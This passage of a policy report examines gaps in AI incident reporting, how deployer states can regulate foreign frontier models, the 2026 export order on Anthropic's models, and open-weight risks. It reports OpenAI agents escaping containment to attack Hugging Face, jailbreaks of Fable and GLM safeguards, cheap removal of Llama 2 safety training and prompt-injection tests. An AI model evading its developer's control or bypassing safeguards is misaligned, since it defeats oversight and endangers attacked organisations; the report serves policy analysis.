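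Near misses are events that could have caused harm but didn't. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rule that requires developers to report them as a class, although SB 53's deception clause covers one kind. Their example is Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers got into its exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which software uses in place of passwords. Gomez and colleagues rated the case an alert because a criminal could have done the same.

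The problem is most serious for stolen weights. Suppose a thief copies a dangerous model in March and someone uses the copy to injure people in November. SB 53's clause on weights makes the theft reportable only after the injury. By then the developer can no longer contain the theft and may not know that its model was involved. Gomez and colleagues point out that the developer, which also has the least incentive to report, sees the danger first but usually cannot see the harm that follows.

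SB 53's employment provisions use a slightly wider definition of an incident, which, according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, also includes a theft of weights that leads to property damage. An employee's job could therefore involve assessing the risk of an incident that the company has no duty to report.

Another gap is that the rules assess each incident alone. Gomez and colleagues discuss the thousands of users who independently used xAI's Grok to make sexualised images of people, peaking at about 6,700 images an hour. A regulator looking at one image would see a crime against one person, but the cases together warranted escalation. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has the same weakness because it requires a "single incident". Twenty separate cyberattacks that each caused $60 million in damage would add up to $1.2 billion without meeting the definition.

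Gomez and colleagues recommend grouping incidents that share a cause and occur within a set period. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers cybersecurity in the financial sector, is a precedent for looking at patterns of incidents. Grouping would be harder in AI because related incidents may involve several developers that don't share data. Even complete sharing would not have revealed one of the ten cases, a group of influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence, because the campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors found them.

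The remaining gap is in how AI rules handle irreversible harm. Rules in health, finance and cybersecurity treat an event as more serious if it is hard to undo, and escalate it partly for that reason, but no AI rule yet uses irreversibility as a separate test. The AI Act mentions it only for critical infrastructure. Gomez and colleagues propose escalating immediately, without waiting for confirmed harm, when a model has given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, when someone has taken the weights of a model that could greatly help attackers, or when an AI system has evaded its developer's control.

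The last of these would have covered the Hugging Face hack, which happened three months after the paper appeared. The hack and the Medicare breach, where delay mattered more than the size of the harm, are some evidence for the argument. But ten cases are a small sample, and Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might have classified some of them differently.

### Blame and overload

Aviation has long collected reports of near misses, and international rules add a no-blame principle, under which investigators look for the cause of an event to prevent another, not to punish whoever reported it. AI laws do much less to separate learning from enforcement. Illinois sends each report straight to the Attorney General, and New York's office must consider doing so. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face hack led to a subpoena and a lawsuit within four months, and other companies may conclude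 that they should disclose only what the law requires.

But Hugging Face was a victim, and a promise of immunity would leave it worse off. A legislature could give companies less reason to hide near misses by barring prosecutors from using reports of them as evidence, while leaving companies fully liable for harm to others.

A wider duty could also give officials more reports than they can handle. Sidhu and colleagues describe how large numbers of automated alerts already burden the staff who check them. Gomez and colleagues warn that too broad a definition could overwhelm responders. If ten developers each filed 100 near misses a month and an official spent two hours on each, the work would require at least 12 full-time staff. An important report could easily wait in the queue. A government database of unrepaired weaknesses would also attract hackers.

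Regulators can limit both problems by requiring less information about minor events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and examines how nine safety-critical industries combine mandatory thresholds with voluntary channels. Under such a system, a developer would report the theft of model weights or a model's escape within hours. It could list routine near misses by type and cause in a quarterly table, perhaps submitted with the summaries of internal risk that large developers already send to California. Officials could then look for patterns without reading a separate report on each near miss.

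The public will see little of this material, because California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Each year from 1 January 2027, California's emergency office must publish anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first report is due a year later and must include any changes to the law that the state's own office recommends. If California keeps to its reading of SB 53, its first report does not have to mention the Hugging Face hack.

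## Regulating models built in another country

A deployer state, meaning a country that hosts no frontier developer, can regulate frontier models mainly through its own market. It can ban a product, require documents from anyone who sells to residents, set conditions for government contracts, and regulate the banks and hospitals that use a model. But its officials cannot inspect a training run in another country. Developer states, mainly the United States and China, host the companies that build frontier models and can regulate them with ordinary domestic law.

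It is hard to say whether some countries have a frontier developer of their own. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though its parent company is American. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but outside estimates put both companies' models below California's compute threshold for a frontier model.

### What twenty jurisdictions have written down

In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues catalogued the rules of 19 middle-power countries and the EU. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, they searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites for laws, guidance, strategies and bills that define a class of general-purpose AI or respond to risks specific to it. They recorded each section that dealt with assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses,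 or reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when a full search found nothing on a subject. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

The search found 101 documents with 382 relevant provisions. Only 85 of these provisions (22%) are in binding law, and more than half of those are from the EU and Brazil. About half of the jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own. France and Germany rely on EU law, and all 25 of Japan's provisions are in guidance or strategy documents.

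Six of the 136 provisions on evaluation are binding. Schwab and colleagues write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but in their detailed findings they also count Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act. Korea's risk duties fall on "AI business operators", who can be developers or deployers, which may explain the inconsistency. Most of the non-binding provisions name a kind of test without setting a pass mark, and 90 of the 136 provisions let the party under evaluation test itself.

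Britain has 44 provisions, more than almost any other jurisdiction outside the EU. Twelve are binding, all in the Online Safety Act and the Crime and Policing Act, and none of them places a duty on the company that built a general-purpose model. AISI, Britain's AI evaluation body, has no statutory mandate. Eleven of the jurisdictions have created a body to evaluate AI, but only the European AI Office can act on its findings.

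| Approach to evaluation | Examples | What happens if a developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The law places a duty on the developer | EU | The Commission can fine it or restrict the model |
| The government tests models by agreement | Britain, Canada, Japan | The test does not take place |
| The government publishes test methods | Singapore, India | Nothing |
| An existing supervisor or public buyer sets conditions | Australia, United Arab Emirates | The developer may lose customers |

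The same pattern holds for incident reporting. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty outside the EU for developers to report serious incidents. Australia, where OpenAI's agent breached the Medicare portal in June, had only two reporting provisions of any kind.

These counts are a rough measure. A strict section and a weak one each count once, and the categories come partly from the AI Act itself, so the EU was likely to score well. A rule's legal status can also be a poor guide to its effect. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". A bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores its central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence, although the guidance is not law. In both examples, a domestic authority already supervises or pays the firms, which is rarely true of a foreign AI laboratory.

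### The June 2026 export order

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of security partners. AISI had helped to prepare the launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), AISI, the US government and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards.

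Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received the export-control order that barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either model. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it switched both models off for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail, so most of what outsiders know comes from Anthropic. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested older and weaker models and reported that many of them, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws.

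On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over when its other partners, including those abroad, would regain access to Mythos.

The United States gained a lot in those weeks. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms in ordinary programming. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Users in every country got the new filter and its false alarms, though Anthropic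 said it had settled the changes with the US government and American companies.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. They conclude that a developer state can withdraw access within days, even from its allies. They accept that the danger to national security lies mostly in the future, because most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software. Anthropic's less powerful models stayed available throughout, so customers lost the best tool but could fall back on another.

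Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the administration used export controls to take Fable off the market for Americans too, knowing that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing it from everyone. Axios had reported that officials first asked Anthropic to delay the release, without success. If this account is right, the order was not aimed at foreign users, who lost access because of a dispute between the administration and Anthropic.

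A deployer state could be in a worse position the next time the US government orders a developer to cut off foreign customers. If the developer had learned to verify nationality by then, it could obey the order while continuing to serve Americans. Foreign customers would then lose access without any American customers demanding that the government end the restriction.

Hosting the computers that run a model would not necessarily protect a country from American export controls. In the letter that ended the controls, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for "export, reexport, or in-country transfer". An in-country transfer is one within a foreign country. A British company that passed the model to another British company could therefore have needed American permission, even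 if the model ran in a data centre in Wales.

### Washington's say over British testing

In the second case, which concerned testing rather than use, the Trump administration asked developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, in the autumn of 2026 not to share new models with AISI before release. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed this decision and that developers could again give AISI early access, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor the president's representatives commented immediately, and the report did not name any model that AISI had missed.

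Britain has one of the best government testing teams in the world, and the team had been working with these companies for two years. The episode showed that its access depends on the US government's consent as well as the developer's. A British statute could have required the companies to supply their models, but they would then have faced conflicting demands from the two governments, and the US government had just shown that it could shut down a product in an evening.

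Reuters read the reversal as a softer American stance on international safety work. The administration could reverse itself again, since no treaty or published rule protects AISI's access.

### What China requires of its developers

China regulates its developers before release, mainly to control what their services tell the Chinese public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers any general chatbot open to the public. The company must also use lawfully obtained training data and keep its output in line with "core socialist values", which rules out content that incites people to overthrow the state.

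China's national cybersecurity standards committee set out the test in its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024). The document lists 31 risks, from political content and discrimination to breaches of privacy and commercial secrets. A company must prepare at least 2,000 questions covering these risks and test the model on a sample of at least 1,000. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company must also prepare one set of questions the model should refuse and another it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first set and no more than 5% of a sample from the second.

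These requirements are stricter in one respect than anything in California or the EU, because they set a pass mark. The limit on unnecessary refusals is a sensible safeguard against a company passing by making its model refuse everything. But the questions measure what the model says to an ordinary user, so a high score is not evidence that the model couldn't help a skilled attacker break into a network. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it is not binding.

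The Interim Measures protect people in mainland China and expressly exclude organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public there, so a model sold only abroad needs no assessment under them. Most leading Chinese developers also run a chatbot at home and have that service assessed. A user abroad who downloads the model's weights gets it without the Chinese service's filters and monitoring. AISI and CAISI tested one such model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, in July 2026 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, as Woodward and Rogoyski note.

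A deployer state therefore cannot treat a Chinese registration as a safety certificate, and it has less information about Chinese models than about American ones. Like every large market, China also has the power to shut out foreign services, and it uses it. Under the Interim Measures, officials can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks Chinese rules.

### Making a test the price of entry

The most obvious tool for a country that uses AI models built elsewhere is its control over what companies may sell there. The government could require independent testing of any frontier model before a company may sell it to residents. A developer will comply if the market is worth the trouble.

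Suppose a new model earns $1 billion a month worldwide, and 3% of that comes from one country. If the country requires a 30-day test before sale, the developer can launch everywhere else on time and lose $30 million. Delaying the launch worldwide would cost it $1 billion. The developer will almost certainly launch elsewhere first, and the country's residents will get the model a month late.

Such a law can still be worthwhile for a children's tutor or a medical adviser, where the people at risk are the product's own users. It protects much less against the dangers that frontier AI laws are meant to address. As soon as the model was released abroad, a criminal there could use it to attack hospitals in the country that requires testing, but those hospitals could not use it to find their own weaknesses until the tests were finished.

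Large markets can regulate foreign developers more effectively, and the EU is the main example. Lawyers call the spread of EU rules to other countries the Brussels effect. It was strong in data protection, where companies rebuilt their databases and consent systems to satisfy the EU and then had no reason to keep weaker ones for everyone else.

Schwab and colleagues summarise a disagreement about whether AI companies will follow EU rules worldwide. Christoph (2026) argues that they mostly won't, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork. It can provide the full risk assessment in Europe and whatever local law requires elsewhere, and the second set of documents costs little. Iradukunda (2025) argues that companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice will tend to follow it worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and training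 a separate, less safe version for other markets would be expensive.

Both can be right about different duties. If EU rules lead a developer to train a model to refuse help with nerve agents, a user in Kenya benefits too, but a Kenyan official may never see the 200-page report that the developer sends EU regulators about the same model. OpenAI's apparent use of one safety policy for both the EU and California is some evidence that EU requirements affect what developers do elsewhere, though OpenAI did not publish everything the policy called for.

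A law can also spread when other governments copy it, but few have copied the AI Act's approach to regulating models. Schwab and colleagues found that other jurisdictions have adopted the Act's category of high-risk uses, such as hiring, much more readily than its category of general-purpose models. Only Korea has followed the EU in basing duties on a property of the model itself. Chile's bill follows the AI Act closely, but it has been before the legislature since 2024, and two Chilean experts did not expect it to advance in its present form.

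Companies sometimes choose to stay out of a market. Meta's 2025 licence for Llama 4 withheld the rights to its multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU, though Europeans could still use products that others built on them. A country of five million people has reason to worry that developers will exclude it too, since Meta was willing to restrict access in a market of 450 million.

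### Purchasing power

A government that buys AI can set terms without passing a law. Japan's 2026 procurement guideline requires suppliers to complete check sheets on testing, with verification before a system goes into use and after any major update to the model. New South Wales requires its agencies to ask whether an AI system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows signs of deception.

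Requiring a second check matters because a supplier can replace the model behind a product overnight. If a government tested only the original model, its result would soon be out of date.

Financial supervisors can also put pressure on foreign developers through their customers. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects licensed institutions to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. The central bank has no authority over an American laboratory, but the licensed institutions that buy from the laboratory need the central bank's approval. If 40 banks ask the same developer for the same evidence, the developer has a commercial reason to produce it once and give it to all of them.

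Government procurement conditions work only on companies that want the contract, and only for the product they are selling. Anthropic could answer every question about a chatbot for tax officials without revealing anything about a more powerful model that it uses internally. The government may also need the supplier more than the supplier needs the contract, particularly for cyber defence, where only a few companies offer the best models.

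Schwab and colleagues cite a warning from the policy analyst Anton Leicht that governments could leave public services with worse models and start a round of protectionism if their purchasing conditions favour domestic suppliers. A condition that specifies what evidence a supplier must provide treats all countries' models equally. None of the purchasing rules in Schwab and colleagues' sample favoured domestic suppliers.

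### Acting together

Hacker and colleagues doubt that a small state can enforce its rules abroad, which is also a reason for states to act jointly. In the earlier example, if ten countries that together provided 40% of the model's revenue acted jointly, launching without them would cost the developer $400 million a month instead of $30 million, and one test could satisfy all ten. The developer might then find it cheaper to finish testing before launching anywhere.

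The ten jurisdictions would first have to agree on which models to test. Korea's compute threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, is ten times the EU's, and Korea also requires that a model be state of the art and pose a severe enough risk. A model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore faces the EU's stricter duties but not Korea's. Most of the other jurisdictions have no such threshold and define what they regulate by a written description or by the kind of content a model produces.

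Governments could start with something easier, such as agreeing to use common test procedures and accept one another's results. AISI and its counterparts already cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A country with no power over developers could also send its incident records to the European AI Office, which has that power. But Iradukunda points out that the better-resourced partner tends to choose the agenda and the methods. Kenya might get a response only to incidents that Brussels considers important.

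### Bargaining with computing power

Frontier developers need a great deal of computing power, and some of the countries that use their models control resources needed to supply it. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest ones. Other countries can offer land, electricity and permission to build data centres. Each could ask for something in return, such as early access to models for its testers or a promise not to cut off its access later.

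Most of these bargaining positions are weak. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, so any other country that withdrew its data centres would cause only inconvenience. Taiwan and the Netherlands could do far more damage, but both depend on the United States for their security, and a chip embargo would hurt their own companies first.

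A country hosting a data centre has the most influence before construction begins, because the company wants a quick decision, although it can still go elsewhere. The country could make inspection rights part of the planning agreement. If a developer trained a frontier model there, the country would have physical jurisdiction over the machines during training, which no other deployer state has. The country would be wise to negotiate with Washington at the same time, because a US export order would override a developer's promise of continued supply.

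A state could instead build its own frontier model, but Woodward and Rogoyski think few can. The cost of training one has been growing 2 to 3.5 times each year. At that rate, a programme that could match the leaders today would need 8 to 43 times as much money to match them three years from now. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend more modest kinds of independence, such as running models on domestic computers, sharing regional facilities and keeping skilled people.

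### Leicht's case for regulating deployment

Leicht goes further and thinks deployer states should largely give up trying to constrain frontier development through domestic law. As Schwab and colleagues present the argument, the EU's attempt has run into repeated delays, and enforcing it against American companies is politically fragile. International agreements cannot bind an American government that sees control of its AI industry as a strategic necessity. Technology rules that apply beyond a state's borders worked better when few politicians paid attention to them. Leicht therefore thinks deployer states should regulate how people and organisations use AI within their borders.

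Of the 127 prohibitions in the mapping study, 90 forbid a use of AI, 24 concern a system's capabilities, and 13 forbid a result. About half of the prohibitions on uses are binding, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. A court can punish a local employer for using a biased hiring tool without help from the tool's foreign developer.

Woodward and Rogoyski offer some support with a different argument, that much of the near-term danger comes from how people deploy and contain capable models. Their main example is OpenAI's failure to contain the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But that failure happened during the developer's own internal testing, so no rule for hospitals or banks in another country would have applied to it.

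Rules on local use of AI will not stop attacks from abroad. A criminal in another country who uses a foreign model to break into a power company is not a deployer within the victim's jurisdiction. The victim's government can still strengthen the power company's defences.

Leicht's advice is good for harms that occur through domestic institutions, which are most of the harms people face today. It gives a small state little help with rare catastrophic harms, but no other option helps much either. A parliament that follows the advice would still have reasons to keep some means of influencing developers, such as a trained testing team, which costs little and is hard to create in a crisis.

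### The British dispute of December 2026

Britain has more to bargain with than most deployer states, including AISI, Google DeepMind's London headquarters and a large market. Its government had still not decided how to use them. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that ministers wanted to lead on AI regulation but could not agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should address. By 2 December, the government had decided to seek international agreement first and consider its own law afterwards, despite pressure from Parliament, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026).

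Three days later, at the Doha Forum in Qatar, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, warned of "potentially catastrophic risks", including the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons and to attack the cryptography that protects the world economy (Inquisitr, *MI6 chief Blaise Metreweli warns of 'potentially catastrophic risks' from AI*, 2026). She asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to allow independent testing before release, and called for crisis hotlines with China (Lin, *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*, 2026).

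The MI6 chief wanted models tested before release because "Released models cannot be recalled" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*). This is true of models whose weights are public, but Anthropic was able to recall Fable within hours in June because the weights had never left its control. It did so on American orders, and Britain has no comparable power.

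The next day, on the BBC's Sunday politics programme, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected calls for a British law requiring such testing. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports him arguing that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, and that a British law passed alone could restrict the country's access to technology developed there. The headline on Constantin's report of the interview quotes Reynolds as calling an AI law "not something any one country could pass".

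Reynolds is right that a British law would not stop a dangerous model from being built or used abroad. His second argument, about losing access, is harder to judge. Since August 2025 the EU has required developers to evaluate their most capable models, and Anthropic still brought Fable back for users worldwide in July 2026. However, the EU's market is several times the size of Britain's, its duty does not include a government test before release, and the Commission could not yet impose fines when Fable returned.

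A country can also lose access to foreign models without having an AI law. Britain had no frontier AI statute when its users lost access to Fable in June, or when Washington asked developers in the autumn to keep their new models from AISI. Not legislating may avoid giving a company a reason to withhold its models, but it does not prevent the American government from restricting access.

Parliament has options between doing nothing and banning untested models. It could give AISI a statutory right to request information from companies that sell frontier models in Britain, and require those companies to explain any refusal publicly. It could also pass a testing requirement that takes effect only when enough other countries adopt the same one. Neither would give a developer much reason to leave the British market, and the second would show other governments exactly what Britain was proposing.

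The government's preferred route is to use its 2027 G20 presidency to agree common safeguards. Both developer states are members, and between them their governments could require testing of nearly every frontier model. But the G20 works by consensus, so either state could block an agreement, and G20 declarations are not legally binding.

Negotiators who want to forbid dangerous capabilities have little national law to copy. Schwab and colleagues found only one prohibition on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in the twenty jurisdictions, and none on offensive hacking. No prohibition stated the level of capability at which it would apply. Testing is a more promising subject for an agreement, because eleven of the jurisdictions already have evaluation bodies and China already requires its own tests. An agreement could begin with each developer state letting foreign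 testers examine a model before release. Metreweli asked the companies to allow this, and the US government briefly told them not to do it for Britain.

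## Models whose weights anyone can download

Metreweli's warning that nobody can recall a released model applies fully to open-weight models. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that publishes the weights permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, improve safeguards, control access or withdraw the model.

If a tester discovers a month after release that a model can help someone make a nerve agent, the developer can take down the download page and publish a safer version, but people who have the old one can keep using it. The developer can't see what they do with it, so it may first learn of an attack from news reports. Incident rules that rely on developers to notice problems therefore work badly for these models. A developer can stop selling access to a model but can't undo publishing it, which is a good reason to demand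 stronger evidence that it is safe before publication.

### How long the safeguards last

In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai gave its GLM-5.3 model three kinds of protection, according to a news-agency report by Baptista and Chen: software that screens risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, so someone who runs a private copy can leave out the other two.

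The training was weak as well. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells a restricted competitor, but government testers have found similar weaknesses in other Chinese open models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, released in June, refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but none of ten tasks that required it to build an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to attack a system.

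CAISI tested the model's refusals using only prompts. It calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone with the weights can also train it to stop refusing. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish spent less than $200 removing the safety training from several of Meta's Llama 2 models, after which the largest refused only about 1% of harmful requests.

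Safeguards that protect the user last longer, because the user has no reason to remove them. CAISI also tested whether outsiders could hijack GLM-5.2 by hiding instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents it reads. None of the 31 publicly known attacks worked. Anyone who downloads the model keeps that protection, whether they are a company sorting its email or a criminal.

A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering out text about biological threats before training models of 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training and did not visibly harm the models' other abilities. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of text, and the protection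 was more than ten times as durable as the alternatives the researchers tried.

Filtering is the most promising protection so far, but it has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. The experiment used models far smaller than GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion parameters, and a larger model might work out some of the missing facts. Filtering suits biology better than hacking, because a developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general assistant, while a model trained without material on software flaws would be a poor programmer.

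### The gap between open and closed models

Most estimates from 2026 put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. AISI's July study compared the hacking skills of GLM-5.2 with those of earlier closed models. CAISI did the same and also compared general ability. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses Epoch's separate index for hacking. The newest comparison, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), covers a Moonshot model.

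| Measurement | Open model | Closed model at the same level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, May | Best open models since January 2026 | Frontier average | 4 months |
| AISI, hacking, July | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on single tasks, Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, general ability, July | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
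| Lee and Barry, hacking, October | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Frontier of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, hacking, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 5 months |

These figures show no clear trend. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from between six and ten months during most of 2025, and in December judged that it had "broadly held" since July. On general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The estimates compare release dates, but a closed developer may have used its model internally for months before releasing it, so its real lead is probably longer.

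Open models keep becoming more dangerous even if they stay equally far behind closed ones. In July, NIST reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had completed "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a company, in one of ten attempts. By November anyone could download its successor, which matched Mythos 5 on three newer networks with stronger security. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that the successor refused none of AISI's hacking tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42. Neither the successor nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest network. A week earlier, AISI had described Zero Energy as its hardest network, and OpenAI's two newest models solve that one reliably.

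Most of the capable open models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) explains that China could change its policy, since Xi Jinping called in July for both openness and "security and controllability". For now, Western governments have little authority over the leading publishers of open weights.

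### What a six-month gap is worth

Suppose that on 1 January an American company finishes a model that can break into ordinary company networks, and that open developers need six months to match it. If the company sells the model to everyone without safeguards, criminals have the ability at once, but if it sells only to vetted defenders, criminals can't download a model with the same ability until around 1 July. The restriction delays wide access by six months, and keeping it longer adds little.

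The value of the delay depends on how many defenders repair their systems during it. Suppose 1,000 hospitals have a flaw that the model can exploit. If a tenth of the hospitals still at risk repair it each month, 531 remain vulnerable on 1 July. If early access to the model raises that share to a quarter, 178 remain vulnerable. If none repair it, all 1,000 remain vulnerable and the restriction has only postponed the attacks. At the faster rate, a gap of four months would leave 316 hospitals vulnerable, so even small changes in the gap matter.

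Something like this happened with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues report that the company gave the model to trusted defenders from April 2026, and that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. In September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that an open model, GLM-5.3, had similar abilities. Lee and Barry's index places GLM-5.3 lower, level with the closed models of early 2026 that preceded Mythos Preview. Both may be right, because Anthropic was comparing the ability to build complete attacks without help, while the index measures overall skill. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest that the defenders' head start had ended by November in any case.

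Defenders also need to get repairs installed, because a published repair can help attackers until users install it. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Defenders who use their head start only to find flaws may therefore gain little.

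A restriction could delay open models by more than six months if their developers had been learning from the closed model's answers, or by less if someone stole the model's weights first.

### The case for openness

Open weights also have benefits, several of which AISI lists in the study that warns about misuse. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. It can adapt the model to its work and pay only for computing, and the developer cannot change or withdraw the hospital's copy. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights.

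Outside researchers can examine an open model without the developer's permission, whereas the evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic work under terms those companies set. CAISI, for example, downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers. Outside researchers would still need the developer's help to learn how the developer uses more powerful models internally.

Competition from open models lowers prices. AISI paid an average of $6.12 a task with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on tasks that both models always solved. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, has argued that open weights discourage investment in frontier models. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, replies that customers will keep paying for the best models if they are worth the extra money, and that free software such as Linux did not stop companies investing in computing.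 The comparison with Linux is reasonable for prices, but it leaves out the risk that new open models will be better at breaking into computer systems than earlier ones.

Open models can help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a criminal gang can. Both sides will have the same model, so whoever can put it to use faster has the advantage. Large technology companies may be able to keep up with attackers, but a small clinic with old equipment probably can't.

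Open weights also give countries without a frontier developer some independence, because no foreign government can switch off a copy they already have. An article in Lawfare describes how Z.ai promoted GLM-5.2 as free from borders just after Washington had cut off foreign users of Fable and Mythos. The same week, Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen.

But Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, sees a new dependency, in which China gives away the weights and sells the technology around them. A city can keep its existing model forever and still need Chinese companies for better versions, support or hardware. This dependence is weaker than relying on an API, because the city has time to find another supplier.

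### What one more release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2024 judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond that of existing technology. A model that explains how phishing works adds almost none, because anyone can find the same information with a search engine. An assessor identifies a specific threat, considers what an attacker could do without the model and how well existing defences work, and then looks for evidence that the model makes a difference. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial made a similar comparison between novices who had AI and novices who had only the internet.

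The test helps guard against blaming AI for dangers that already exist, and it prevents pointless restrictions. If three models that anyone can download already write a certain kind of malicious code as well as a fourth does, blocking the fourth protects nobody. The EU's Code of Practice applies this logic to model theft by excusing developers from its security requirements for any model less capable than one whose weights the public can already download.

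If a regulator judges each release only by the risk it adds, many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose the best open model gives an attacker a 10% chance of success, and the regulator approves any new model that raises this chance by no more than a tenth of its current level. The first release may raise it to 11%, the second to 12.1%, and after 12 approved releases it may reach about 31%.

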